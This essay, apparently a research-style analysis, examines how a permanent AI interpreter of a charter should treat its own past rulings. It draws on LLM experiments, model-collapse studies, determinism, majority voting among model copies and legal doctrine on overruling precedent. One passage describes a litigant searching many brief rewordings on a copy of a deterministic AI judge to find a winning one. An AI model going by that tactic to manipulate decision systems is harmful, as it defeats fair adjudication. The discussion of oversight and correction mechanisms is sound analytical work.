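In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested how seeing its earlier answer affects a model's second answer to a factual question. The model chose between two latitudes for a city. It then got a second chance to answer, sometimes with its first answer visible and sometimes with "xx" in its place. It usually also received advice that supposedly came from another AI with a stated accuracy of between 50% and 100%. The advice agreed with its first answer, contradicted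 it or was blank.

Google's Gemma 3 12B answered 2,000 questions under every combination of these conditions. It changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. It never changed its answer when the first answer was visible and the advice was blank. Seeing the first answer gave the model no new information about the city, so it had no good reason to become more confident.

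Kumaran and colleagues also found the opposite fault. Gemma 3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview gave much more weight to advice that contradicted them than to advice that agreed with them, and this pattern did not fit the rules of probability.

If a permanent interpreter had the same two habits, its formal doctrine might matter less than its designers expected. Even if they told it that it was free to reconsider its 60-day ruling, it would tend to repeat the ruling when shown it, as long as nobody objected. If a party did object, the interpreter might give way too easily. Rulings would then last longest where the people they harmed could not afford a lawyer. However, the models in this experiment are no longer new, and a two-way choice about a city's latitude is very different from a contested legal hearing.

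### What past cases do to a new decision

Yao and colleagues tested a setup closer to a court with a log of precedents. They gave a model a written policy, a request and three past cases, and told it to decide by applying the policy to the facts. The past cases were copies of the request with a few details changed. The researchers could switch the decision recorded for each past case without changing its facts, or switch the facts and leave out the decision.

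In one example, a customer asks for a refund on a computer game after an update removed the online mode that the shop had advertised. He bought it nine days ago and has played it for three hours. The policy guarantees a refund within 14 days of purchase if the customer has played for less than two hours, and leaves other requests to the company's discretion. DeepSeek denied the refund six times out of six when it was given three similar requests marked as denied, and approved it six times out of six when the same three were marked as approved.

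Across the 65 close calls, switching the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised DeepSeek's approval rate by about 42 percentage points and Luna's by about 33. So editing a single line in a log can overturn a precedent, which a single training example can't do.

The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. Without any recorded decisions, DeepSeek approved 33% of requests when the three past cases were strong and 59% when they were weak. A request with three hours of play may look worse beside requests with one hour, just as a 58-day record would look long beside three 40-day records.

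| Recorded decision on the past cases | Approval beside stronger past cases | Approval beside weaker past cases |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 44% | 74% |
| None | 33% | 59% |
| Deny | 6% | 29% |

Without any past cases at all, DeepSeek approved 55% of the requests.

Under the result model of precedent, a company that approved weaker requests than this one must approve this one too, and DeepSeek did so 74% of the time. If the company denied stronger requests, it must deny this one, and DeepSeek approved only 6%. In the other two labelled combinations, the precedents don't settle the matter, and DeepSeek approved 44% and 29%. The comparison is rough because the past cases could differ from the request in several ways at once. But DeepSeek seems to have followed something like precedent without being told to treat past cases as binding, although it refused about a quarter of the requests that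 strict consistency would have required it to approve.

Some of the effect of the past cases' facts may be a mistake by the model. If the stronger past cases only helped it notice what a request lacked, they should have lowered approval mainly for requests that deserved refusal. Three people judged 40 of the requests from the written policies alone. The stronger cases lowered approval about as much for requests the three would have approved (25 points) as for those they would have denied (23 points).

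The effect of the recorded decisions depended heavily on how similar the past cases were. Switching the decisions in the three cases moved approval by 43 points when the cases were near-copies of the request itself, but by only 9 when they were near-copies of a different request under the same policy. The effect was also small, about 4 points, for requests that had mostly not been close calls to begin with. If an interpreter kept a log, its search program would therefore partly determine how strongly precedent bound it. The interpreter would follow its past rulings closely if the program found near-copies, but pay them little attention if it found looser matches.

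In most of these tests the researchers wrote the recorded decisions, so the model was following somebody else's rulings. In one smaller test, which used the model's own rulings, DeepSeek decided three easy cases in a conversation and then a close one. The easy cases either all clearly deserved approval or all clearly deserved denial. DeepSeek approved the close case about 9 percentage points less often after three approvals than after three denials, but the result is consistent with no effect. Easy cases are also the least likely to bind a hard one. Nobody in this research gave a model its own rulings on close cases and told it they were binding, which would be the most useful experiment here.

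The researchers also tested the effect of errors in the log by reversing a quarter of the recorded decisions, choosing the cases the search was most likely to find. This moved new decisions about 40 points toward the errors. The shift fell to between 5 and 10 points when a checking model first re-decided each past case from its facts and its new decision replaced the recorded one. But the improvement fell short of their target on the measure they had chosen in advance, which also counted the checking model's own mistakes.

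Rechecking each precedent before using it would be a sensible precaution against clerical errors. As a general policy, it would abolish stare decisis, because an interpreter that re-decides every precedent will follow only the rulings it still agrees with.

### When a model learns from its own output

If the makers did train the interpreter on its own rulings, they would run into a problem called model collapse, which Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024. As in the research on iterated learning, each learner learns from the previous one's output, but here the learners are neural networks. The researchers trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each later model on text written by the one before it. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval church towers had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

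When each version of an AI interpreter is trained on the previous version's rulings, rare kinds of ruling disappear first. Suppose one ruling in a thousand recognises an exception for records that doctors need in an emergency, and each round of training uses 500 rulings from the round before. There is about a 61% chance that none of the 500 mentions the exception. In that case, the next version would be trained without any examples of the exception and would produce none for the version after that.

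In Shumailov's main experiments, each generation's output replaced the data before it. In 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that adding the new data to the old instead prevents collapse. In a simple statistical model, they proved that the error grows with every round when new data replaces old, but stays below a fixed limit when data accumulates.

The difference resembles the one between an interpreter that copies its latest ruling and one that follows the average of all its rulings. Suppose the founders leave 100 estimates of the limit, right on average but typically off by six days. The interpreter learns the average, which is typically off by 0.6 day, and produces 100 new estimates that scatter around it in the same way. If each round learns only from the round before, the typical error grows to 6 days after 100 rounds. If each round learns from all the estimates so far,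 the new batch is only one part in k of the total, so its error counts for only 1/k as much. The typical error after k rounds is then

0.6 × √(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²) days,

which never exceeds about 0.77 day, however many rounds follow.

Accumulating data slows the effect of a constant bias but never quite stops it, as with an average of past rulings. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues later found, in *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), that even one artificial example in a thousand can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. This is compatible with the earlier result, because an error can stay below a ceiling without shrinking to zero.

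The original data in these experiments consists of many worked examples, such as an estimate of 48 days, which later rounds can't reinterpret. The charter is one sentence, and the interpreter has to read the word "necessary" with weights that its own rulings may have changed, so keeping the founding text in view may not be enough to keep the interpreter safe. A closer equivalent to the original data would be a charter that came with several hundred cases decided by the founders, which the makers included in every round of training.

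### Teaching by cases as well as rules

Some researchers already want to guide AI with decided cases. Constitutional AI, a method developed by Anthropic, trains a model using a written list of principles. Buyl and colleagues note that in Anthropic's original version, the model drew one principle at random each time it criticised an answer or compared two answers. Drawing at random doesn't settle which principle should take priority when two conflict, so somebody or something has to use discretion.

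Buyl and colleagues measured how people and models used that discretion in two large sets of safety judgements, and found that the people who labelled the answers often used it arbitrarily. A reward model, a program that learns to score answers as people would, could imitate the labellers' priorities closely, but the language models trained using its scores did not reliably adopt those priorities. The priorities of GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed significantly from people's. Training alone may therefore fail to pass on a way of interpreting a text to an AI.

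Quan Ze Chen and Amy Zhang's method, Case Law Grounding, retrieves a community's past decisions and uses them to decide new cases. Yao and colleagues report that Chen and Zhang found precedents brought decisions closer to the right answer than general rules did in most of the communities they studied. In 2023, K. J. Kevin Feng and colleagues proposed building repositories of cases. Experts would identify the features that matter in a field, an AI would write variations on real questions, and members of the public would judge them.

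Caputo argues that developers should combine rules and cases more carefully, as law does. He compares Constitutional AI to Ronald Dworkin's theory, in which judges look for the principles that best justify the law as a whole. He compares the case-based methods to Cass Sunstein's account of analogy, in which judges can agree about a case without agreeing on a theory. A permanent interpreter might find Sunstein's approach safer early on, because a ruling that claims less contains less that could later prove wrong. In both of the case-based projects, though, the precedents are human decisions, so they bind an AI to people's judgement rather than to its own earlier rulings.

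Another approach is to make the rules less ambiguous. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Luxi He and colleagues treat a panel of AI models as reasonable interpreters and look for rules on which the panel disagrees. They either rewrite the rule or add instructions on how to read it, like the canons that courts use for statutes. Both methods made the panel's judgements more consistent. No one can rewrite the founding text of a permanent interpreter, but its makers could set the canons before its first case.

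In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to interpret unclear passages in the way that makes the document the most coherent version of itself. Claude is to be guided by the text, Anthropic's explanations and views about particular cases, and Claude's understanding of Anthropic's broader intentions. Claude's own earlier answers are not on this list, so they gain no authority from having come first. Anthropic can leave them out because it expects to revise the document and can add a new explanation whenever Claude's readings go wrong. A permanent interpreter that left out its own rulings would have only the text and any explanations its founders had left.

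### Does software make law harder to change?

Crootof (2019) argues in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In* that putting legal rules into software gives them a new kind of permanence. The common law is already slow to change, but it is renewed as judges learn, retire and die. An AI trained on past decisions changes only if someone decides to retrain it and pays for the work. Meanwhile, officials, contracts and other programs come to depend on the existing version, and groups that benefit from it lobby to keep it.

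People are also less likely to notice a rule in software than a law passed by a legislature, because they may take the options on a screen for granted. Crootof expects that even human judges who work with such a system may come to see its framing of a case as the only one. She writes mainly about courts that combine people and AI, but says her concerns apply at least as strongly to an AI working alone. Eugene Volokh has suggested replacing AI judges every three years so that they keep up with changing values, but that remedy is unavailable if the interpreter is permanent.

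Crootof's article describes AI as brittle and confined to narrow tasks, which is no longer a fair description. Her argument about lock-in doesn't depend on this, because a whole economy could still be built around the rulings of a very capable interpreter.

A good reply to Crootof is that software is often easier to correct than a judiciary. Manchanda and colleagues make this case for algorithms in criminal justice. Researchers can test a formula on thousands of cases, find a bias and change the formula, but they can't do that with a judge, and appeal courts usually defer to her. Retraining 21 magistrates to agree with one another would take a long time, while one update would reach every copy of an AI. But Manchanda and colleagues are defending simple, public formulas that anyone can inspect. They distrust systems too complicated to understand, and a neural network that can interpret a constitution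 would be one of those.

Whether the reply succeeds also depends on who may make the change. When a government uses an AI to process bail cases, officials can order an update, and voters can replace the officials. Nobody has that authority over a permanent interpreter. If a group of engineers could update it, they would be the higher court that the scenario rules out, and anyone who wanted to change the constitution would try to capture or bribe them. Its designers would therefore have good reason to make it as hard to modify as possible, which would remove the main advantage software has over judges.

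Crootof accepts that lock-in can be a deliberate and reasonable choice, as when Odysseus had himself tied to the mast. But Odysseus bound only himself, for one voyage, and his crew could untie him afterwards.

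## Could the interpreter decide every case afresh?

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* describes a judge that decides each unclear case with no memory of earlier ones. An institution with a complicated goal would store that goal as a mind, perhaps an AI system that had spent a long time learning what the founders meant and discussing difficult examples with them. When nobody could tell what the goal required, the institution would start the stored mind from its original state, describe the situation and ask for a judgment.

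Under the records charter, the court would start the judge for a 58-day case, give it the charter and the facts, take its ruling and shut it down. For the next case, the court would start the judge again with no record of the first.

Deciding every case afresh removes the drift that comes from experience, so the millionth litigant gets the same judge as the first. A clinic at 52 days can't win by comparing itself with a clinic at 50, because the judge has no access to the earlier case. Nor can the judge come to see records as hospitals do after deciding a thousand hospital cases in a row.

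But the judge still has to learn about the case, and Finnveden and his coauthors admit that this could shift its judgment, particularly if the world has changed a lot. Suppose that three centuries from now, doctors keep a running simulation of each patient instead of a file. The judge would need a long briefing on what a simulation contains and what it means to erase one. Its ruling might depend on whether the briefing opened with the patients whom simulations had saved or the patients whose employers had spied on them.

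They propose starting many copies, giving each a different summary with the arguments in a different order, and letting the copies compare conclusions. The copies could also advise on how to brief further copies. They think this would remove much of the arbitrariness, though perhaps not all of it.

Comparing copies would also help detect drift. If a copy's ruling depends on which argument it heard first, and the copy thinks the order shouldn't matter, something has gone wrong. The institution could also give a fair summary of the ruling to a copy that knows less about the case, and see whether it objects that the ruling breaks a rule it never wanted broken. But that copy might object only out of ignorance. A judge that had never heard of simulations might be appalled that a hospital could keep a simulation for a patient's whole life. Finnveden and his coauthors say that the line between drift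 and a proper response to new facts depends on the goal.

If the copies can't agree, a cautious institution could choose an option that is safe but not ideal. It could then train weaker AI systems to recognise the troublesome argument and keep it away from the judge. This seems a poor policy for a court, which would be barring litigants from making an argument because some copies had found it persuasive.

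The authors also warn that resetting a human mind this way would raise severe ethical problems. The same may be true of an AI whose welfare matters morally, although they think designers may be able to create systems that resetting doesn't harm.

### The same answer without precedent

A frozen, deterministic judge always produces the same output from the same input, so it would decide two identical cases identically even without a doctrine of precedent (stare decisis). Kornhauser (1989) argued similarly in *An Economic Perspective on Stare Decisis* that a human judge whose principles never change will treat identical cases alike without the doctrine. He thought it was hardest to justify for a court with one judge who hears every case.

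Precedent can matter only where the judge's answers would otherwise vary. They might vary because of randomness in the computer, the wording of the case, the order of the arguments or something the judge has learned. Restarting the judge removes what it learned from earlier cases, and engineers can remove most of the randomness.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which engineers asked an open model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, with the temperature set to zero. The model gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens (words or pieces of words), but then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and the other eight in "New York City".

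The engineers traced the differences to rounding, which varied with the number of requests the server processed together. When they fixed the order of the additions, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, an improved version of the fix took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

Such methods have seen limited use because they slow servers down. In January, *LLM-42* (2026) reported that developers mostly used them for debugging and checking. In one test, a single request for a deterministic answer cut a server's total output by 56%. By August, *CoRun* (2026) had described a method that produced between 15% and 324% more output than the earlier approach. Either method would probably be fast enough for a constitutional court.

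Keeping the answers the same for centuries would be harder. Thinking Machines Lab notes that different chips or software may still produce different results. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that even the number of chips can affect them. Models that reason at length are especially vulnerable, because a tiny rounding difference near the start can change the whole argument. According to *Vosti* (2026), determinism has to hold across the whole system, including the software that schedules requests and stores partial results. An interpreter that outlived its first computers would need every later machine to reproduce their arithmetic exactly, including the rounding. Digital computers can do this, but it might be slow, and the guardians would have to refuse every upgrade whose results differed even slightly.

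Wording is a more serious problem, because two real cases never arrive in the same words. If the second clinic's lawyer writes a different brief, determinism does not guarantee the same ruling. Coan and Surden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, found that language models' answers are highly sensitive to changes in the prompt and to counterarguments.

The court could reduce each dispute to a standard form listing the type of record, the number of days, the medical use and the patient's wishes. Two clinics with the same entries would get the same ruling. But whoever designed the form would have a lot of influence over the law, since a form with no line for consent would make consent irrelevant. *The Law of Conservation of Judgment* (2024) makes a point like Markou's about constitutional interpretation, that AI only moves the value judgments to another stage.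 If the founders fixed the form permanently, they would have to foresee every fact that might matter. If officials could revise it, they would have some of the power of a higher court.

### Asking a copy in advance

A hospital could plan around a restarted judge without reading any past rulings. It would ask a copy of the judge whether the charter allowed its plan, and expect the court to give the same answer. Forethought's institution depends on similar predictions, because its other AI systems need accurate beliefs about what the central interpreter would decide.

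Letting people ask the interpreter in advance how it would rule might, like past rulings, prevent many lawsuits. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026) notes that, according to economic theories of litigation, disputes reach court when the parties assess them differently. If a patient and a hospital both consult the same judge, they have little left to dispute except the facts.

However, the dispute may be entirely about the facts. A copy can't tell whether the clinic kept the record for 48 days or 58, and it may give a confident answer when it should ask for more information. *Learning When Not to Decide* (2026) tested four leading AI platforms on eligibility decisions, including cases that lacked facts the law required. On those cases the platforms averaged 15% accuracy, because they tended to answer yes or no when they should have deferred. Detailed instructions to defer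 made them too cautious to decide clear cases. A method that made the AI work through a checklist of evidence did much better, with 89% accuracy overall.

A hospital that asks in advance also hasn't heard the patient's side. It could have a second copy of the interpreter argue for the patient, then ask the question in a hundred neutral wordings. *Generative Interpretation* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2024) uses language models in a similar way to measure how ambiguous a contract is. If the interpreter allows 45 days in 97 of the 100 versions but 49 days in only 60, the hospital can roughly estimate the risk of the extra four days, and more precisely than it usually could from past rulings.

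A dishonest litigant could use the same technique. On Jotwell, a site where academics recommend legal scholarship, a review of Arbel and Hoffman's article raises the question of whether smart lawyers could manipulate the method but doesn't pursue it. Suppose a clinic has a bad case, but each rewording of its brief has an independent 5% chance of winning. If it tries 100 versions on its own copy of the judge, it has a 99% chance of finding at least one that wins. Because the judge is deterministic, that version will win again in court, provided nothing else in the judge's input changes. The court could prevent this by writing the brief itself, but then honest hospitals couldn't predict its rulings quite as well.

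Advance questions could also reduce the temptation to be lenient. In the model of precedent by Anderlini, Felli and Riboni, courts are too lenient because they rule after the parties have acted. A copy asked about a 58-day plan before anyone carries it out doesn't face that temptation. The court could get the same benefit by always describing a dispute to the judge as a plan, even when the clinic has already kept the record.

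But a private answer doesn't inform the public, whereas a published ruling can reach patients who would never have thought to ask. The court could publish the judge's answers too, and people would probably use them much as lawyers use case law. The answers would be non-binding forecasts of the judge's rulings, and anyone with a copy of the judge could check them by asking again.

### What voting can correct

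Finnveden and his coauthors suggest that a majority vote among many AI systems with slightly different backgrounds could eliminate drift that is effectively random. Suppose each copy of the judge gets its own briefing and errs 30% of the time, independently of the others. A panel of 11 is wrong only if at least six copies are wrong, and the probability of that is

Σ C(11, k) × 0.3ᵏ × 0.7¹¹⁻ᵏ, for k from 6 to 11,

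where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose which k copies err. The total is about 0.078, so the panel errs about 8% of the time.

Now suppose the copies share a misreading, so that in 30% of cases they all reach the same wrong answer. The panel's error rate stays at 30%, whether it has 11 copies or 11,000. Identical, deterministic copies given identical briefs would also do no better than a single copy, because they would all cast the same vote.

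Real copies would probably fall between these extremes. Suppose each copy has a 90% chance of being wrong in one case out of five, which we can call a trap, and a 15% chance in every other case. The average copy still errs 30% of the time. A panel of 11 gets almost every trap wrong but rarely errs in other cases.

| How the copies err | One copy | 11 copies | Very many copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 30% | 8% | Almost 0% |
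| Together in traps, otherwise independently | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| Always together | 30% | 30% | 30% |

*Odds Law* (2026) proves that, in general, a large enough panel still finds the right answer if shared causes only add noise. But if some situations make each voter more likely to be wrong than right, a large panel will get those situations wrong. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that when one model answers a question many times, the majority vote settles on the model's most frequent answer, whether or not it is correct. If a judge read the limit as 70 days in 55% of its hearings, a panel of 1,001 copies would do so about 99.9% of the time.

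Current AI models share many errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of them, but the vote gave no way to tell which model was right.

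Those were different models, and copies of one model would presumably share even more errors. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports that, in competition mathematics, a model given the same prompt makes the same systematic mistakes whatever its random seed. With an average correlation of 0.3 between errors, eight attempts are equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones. Asking some copies to try small cases first and others to work backwards didn't solve the problem. This is discouraging for the plan to brief copies in different orders, although mathematics problems have no conflicting witnesses whose order could be changed.

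A court could still make better use of the votes than a simple majority does. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) used votes from 28 language models on four tasks to choose how many votes a panel should require when one kind of mistake does more harm than the other. A hospital that wrongly keeps a patient's record can erase it later, but it can't restore one it has erased, so the interpreter might require nine votes out of 11 before ordering erasure. That would make wrongful erasures less common, but hospitals would also keep more patients' records for too long.

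None of this corrects an error that the stored judge had from the beginning. *Practice in Text, Act in Pixels* (2026) gives an example of such errors recurring in small AI models that read text on screens. When a model misread the same piece of text in two separate episodes, it produced the same wrong text 98.9% of the time.

If the stored judge wrongly reads "necessary" as allowing 70 days, it can repeat that mistake in its first year and its thousandth, even if no precedent binds it. Restarting it may even make the mistake last longer, because a judge that remembered its cases might eventually notice that something was wrong.

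### Contradictions, close cases and lost experience

Fresh rulings can contradict one another. In the family-tree example from Christian List's model, the order of cases determined which of three conflicting views the interpreter gave up. A restarted judge could adopt all three in separate cases. Under a longer charter, it could order a hospital to erase a file on day 50 and to show it to the patient on day 60, and the hospital couldn't obey both orders.

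The best reply is to look for contradictions without making old rulings binding. Caputo suggests that a model trained on past cases could check whether a human judge's new decision fits their trend. If a similar program flagged two of the interpreter's rulings as contradictory, the court could restart the interpreter and give it the facts of both cases together, without revealing how either had been decided. This would produce a consistent answer for future cases, but it might come too late for someone who had already acted on an earlier ruling, such as a genealogist who had burned her family tree.

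Close cases raise a similar problem. A judge that decides each case afresh might allow 52 days in one case and forbid 48 in the next. This is different from one clinic winning at 50 days and another losing at 51, which can happen under any limit and is no objection. Suppose the judge's estimates of the limit vary with the wording of the brief and are normally distributed around 50 days, with a standard deviation of six. If the errors are independent, the judge will allow 52 days and forbid 48 in about one in seven pairs of such cases. If it averages 11 independent estimates in each case, this happens in fewer than one pair in fifty.

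Shared errors make voting less useful, but here they make rulings more consistent. A judge that always puts the limit at 60 days will never forbid 48 days and allow 52. It will be wrong about every case between 50 and 60, but it will treat all those clinics alike.

The court could avoid most of these reversals by asking the judge for a limit instead of a verdict. It would ask the same general question each time ("How long may a clinic keep an ordinary patient record?") and compare the answer with the number of days in the case. The judge would give the same limit every time, so the court could store it and reuse it instead of asking again. To an outsider, the stored limit would look like a precedent, but it would have no authority of its own.

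A general question ignores some differences between clinics, but Kornhauser explains that if a court often misjudges a particular fact, such as how useful each record is, it may get more cases right by applying one rule to the whole class. However, the court needs to know which classes to use, and it may discover that psychiatric records need a separate question only after deciding several cases about them.

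The remaining objection is that a restarted judge learns nothing from the consequences of its rulings. Suppose it sets the limit at 50 days, hospitals begin to erase allergy lists that patients still need, and some patients die. At the next hearing, the judge will not know that this happened.

The court could include the consequences of earlier rulings in the brief. A public archive would hold the medical statistics, the testimony and the results of earlier investigations, but not the rulings themselves. The judge could then learn that erasing allergy lists on day 50 had killed people, and treat that as evidence about what is "necessary". This is a good reply, and the archive would also preserve the testimony of people who knew the founders.

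It can't keep the past rulings completely hidden, though. If a judge reads that every hospital in the country has erased its allergy lists on day 50 for ten years, it will easily guess what the court decided. The archive would also contain far more evidence about the rule hospitals had followed than about any alternative. And it would keep growing, so somebody would have to choose which parts to put in each brief.

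## When should the interpreter overrule itself?

An interpreter that can't avoid learning what it decided before may as well keep its precedents and adopt a rule for departing from them. It can't overrule every decision it now thinks wrong, because precedent would then bind it only when it already agreed. In 1966 the House of Lords said that it would depart from a decision "when it appears right to do so", but didn't specify when that would be. American judges have tried to be more specific, and in 2022 they disagreed sharply about when to overrule precedent.

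### The argument in *Dobbs*

In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), the Supreme Court overruled *Roe v. Wade* (1973), which had recognised a constitutional right to abortion, and *Casey* (1992), which had preserved it. The majority gave five reasons. It thought that *Roe* was a damaging error because it took a moral question away from voters, and that *Roe*'s reasoning was very weak. It found *Casey*'s "undue burden" test too vague for judges to apply consistently. It thought the abortion cases had distorted other areas of law. It also found that people did not rely on those cases in the concrete way they rely on rules about property and contracts.

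The dissenters, Breyer, Sotomayor and Kagan (2022), thought both decisions were correct. They also argued that a court needs a special justification for overruling a decision, beyond believing it was wrong. The law or the facts might have changed, for example, or the decision might be less than ten years old, so that few people had relied on it. Without this requirement, they said, new judges could make radical changes "too easy and too fast".

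The majority replied that the US Constitution is very hard to amend, so the country is usually stuck with a mistaken reading until the Court corrects it. Pye (2025), in *Ethics and Stare Decisis*, explains that the Court gives precedent less weight in constitutional cases for this reason. Nobody can amend the records charter at all, so the argument applies fully to a permanent interpreter. The dissenters' concern about instability from new judges doesn't apply, since a permanent interpreter has no successors, but it could produce the same instability if its own readings vary.

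The majority and the dissenters in *Dobbs* both accepted one overruling that a permanent interpreter could imitate. In 1940 the Court allowed schools to make children salute the flag, and three years later, in *Barnette*, it held that schools could not. The *Dobbs* majority said that nothing had changed in between except that the Court had recognised a serious mistake. The dissenters pointed out that few people had yet relied on the first decision and that individual justices had changed their minds. A court that could overrule only when facts or law had changed could not have made this correction, and an interpreter bound by the same rule could not correct a 70-day limit that was wrong from the first day.

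The five factors don't settle whether to overrule that 70-day ruling. It is workable, since counting 70 days is easy. If the interpreter has built rules on inspection and complaints around it, that could be a reason to overrule it before the damage spreads, or a reason to leave it alone because so much would have to change. The *Dobbs* dissenters made the second kind of argument when they compared constitutional rights to a Jenga tower. Reliance is also disputed. A hospital can produce receipts for its deletion software, but a patient who told her doctor more because she expected the record to be deleted has nothing similar to show. The *Dobbs* majority's preference for concrete reliance would tend to favour the hospital.

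*The Thrust and Parry of Stare Decisis in the Roberts Court* (2023) pairs arguments against precedents with the replies available to their defenders. When one justice calls a precedent outdated, another can reply that it has stood the test of time. When one complains that a test is too flexible, another can praise its flexibility. Precedent still controls many clear cases, but the justices have considerable freedom in close ones. A writer at The Volokh Conspiracy thought that both sides in *Dobbs* had argued well, and that much of their disagreement was about how bad a decision *Roe* was.

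On a human court, a dissenter can supply the opposing argument, but a permanent interpreter would have to write that argument itself before overruling anything. It could also gradually loosen or tighten its test for overruling if that test came from its own rulings, just as it could move the 50-day limit. Gentithes describes how *Janus*, a 2018 case about union fees, became the leading authority on when to overrule, and how justices of different political views then used it to argue against other precedents.

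### Overruling only clear mistakes

Caleb Nelson, a law professor, proposed a narrower test in a 2001 article, *Stare Decisis and Demonstrably Erroneous Precedents*. A legal text often allows more than one reasonable reading. Under his test, a later court should normally keep a precedent that adopted one of them, even if the court would have chosen another, but should overrule a precedent that adopted an unreasonable reading.

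Gary Lawson argues that courts shouldn't follow precedents that conflict with the Constitution, and the moderator of the Federalist Society's *Showcase Panel IV* placed him at one end of the debate. Nelson's test is less drastic because it leaves many second-best readings in place. According to LexBlog, Justice Clarence Thomas took a similar position in a 2020 case about jury verdicts, saying that the Court should follow a precedent within "the realm of permissible interpretation".

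In the earlier example, where "necessary" allows any limit from 45 to 55 days, an interpreter that had settled on 52 would keep that limit even if it came to prefer 50. It would, however, overrule the 70-day ruling. This would prevent much pointless change, since a careful interpreter's readings should mostly vary within the reasonable range.

But the interpreter also decides how wide the range of reasonable answers is. The Volokh Conspiracy quotes Nelson's observation that someone who thinks the law is more determinate will find more precedents "demonstrably erroneous". An overconfident interpreter might think that only 50 days was reasonable and overrule its 52-day decision as a clear mistake. It could guard against this by asking several copies of itself to defend the old ruling, and overruling only if none of them could produce a respectable argument. This would at least catch a mistake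 about the range, unless every copy made the same one.

The same Volokh Conspiracy post raises the question whether a judge who is completely certain that a precedent is wrong should overrule it however much people have relied on it. Nelson's test treats a three-year-old error and a three-hundred-year-old one alike. That is simple, but overruling the older one could be very expensive when whole industries have come to depend on it.

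### Keeping the decision but not its influence

Ronald Dworkin offered a way to limit a mistake without fully undoing it. In his 1975 essay *Hard Cases*, he imagined Hercules, a judge with superhuman skill who looks for the principles that best justify a legal system's statutes and precedents as a whole. No set of principles will justify all of them, so Hercules has to treat some as mistakes.

A precedent normally settles the question the court decided, and its underlying principle also influences other cases. Dworkin called this influence its gravitational force. When Hercules decides that a precedent is a mistake, he denies it that force. Depending on the kind of mistake, he may still let it settle the original question.

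Hercules can't call a decision a mistake merely because it is inconvenient. He might show that its principle is unjust or no longer appeals to lawyers. He also has to limit how many mistakes he finds, because a theory that discards most precedents hardly justifies the legal system as a whole.

Under this approach, clinics could still keep ordinary patient records for 70 days, but a school could not cite that limit to keep a pupil's record for 65 days, and the interpreter could not use it to justify longer periods for complaints. This would stop the mistake from spreading, which matters when an interpreter applies its rulings to every kind of dispute.

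The Supreme Court did something similar when it kept baseball's exemption from antitrust law but refused to extend it to boxing or football. Baseball players could fairly ask why they had fewer rights than football players, and patients could ask why they have fewer rights than pupils. If most cases come from clinics, confining the 70-day ruling to clinics leaves most of its harm in place. The interpreter could confine it further, to the one clinic that won the original case, but that would effectively overrule it.

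### Letting rulings fade with age

A ruling could also lose weight on a fixed schedule, so that no early mistake keeps its full protection forever. Suppose the interpreter must be 90% confident that a new ruling is wrong before overruling it, and the part of that threshold above 50% halves every fifty years. The threshold would then fall to 70% after fifty years, 60% after a hundred and 55% after a hundred and fifty.

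But people's reliance on a ruling often grows as its weight fades. The *Dobbs* dissenters argued that women's reliance on abortion rights had grown stronger over fifty years. If rulings lost weight with age, an old ruling would be easiest to overrule when the change would be most disruptive. If rulings instead became harder to overrule with age, the interpreter's earliest mistakes would become the hardest to correct.

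Some kinds of evidence lose value with age. A 70-day ruling based on how long clerks took to copy paper files should lose weight once the clerks and paper are gone. But what the founders said about the word "necessary" is just as informative three centuries later. The interpreter should therefore record its reasons for each ruling and give less weight to the ones that become outdated.

The interpreter should also measure a ruling's age from the last time it seriously reconsidered the question. If every citation reset that age, a frequently cited ruling would never lose force. Even 300 years of automatic repetition doesn't show that a ruling holds up under scrutiny, because repeating it doesn't involve reconsidering it.

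### Changing the law only for the future

A court overruling a decision could announce that the new rule will apply only from a later date, leaving the old rule in place for past events. In a 1932 dispute over railway charges, the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution allowed this. Montana's highest court had rejected one of its own precedents for future cases but still applied it to the parties, who had acted while it was the law.

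An interpreter could announce in March that the 70-day limit will become 50 days next January. Hospitals would have time to change their software, and nobody would face a penalty for having followed the old ruling. The delay would harm patients whose records the hospitals keep too long in the meantime.

Whether the patient who brought the case should benefit from the new rule is a hard question. If she gains nothing, people will have less reason to challenge bad rulings. If she alone benefits, the interpreter treats her better than other patients in the same position. The Supreme Court faced this problem in *Miranda*. Ernesto Miranda benefited from the new rule about police warnings, but most defendants who had already been tried did not. In 1987 the Court decided that new rules for criminal cases must apply to every case still open on appeal, partly because it had been treating similar defendants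 differently.

A notice period with a fixed payment to the successful challenger might be a tolerable compromise for the records charter. It would preserve her incentive to bring a challenge without giving her a different legal limit from everyone else.

### When is a change worth its cost?

*Deliberative Democratic Precedent* (2023) describes American doctrine as requiring judges to weigh the benefits of following a precedent against the harm. Simple arithmetic shows how a very long future affects that balance. The numbers are illustrative, with benefits and harm in the same arbitrary units.

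Suppose either the new reading is right and the old one wrong, or the reverse. Let p be the probability that the new reading is right, h the harm that a wrong rule does each year, T the number of years the chosen rule will stand and R the one-off cost of changing it. If the interpreter keeps the old rule, the expected harm is phT. If it changes the rule, it pays R and still expects harm of (1 − p)hT, because the new reading may be wrong. Change is worthwhile when

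phT > (1 − p)hT + R,

which rearranges to

p > 1/2 + R/(2hT).

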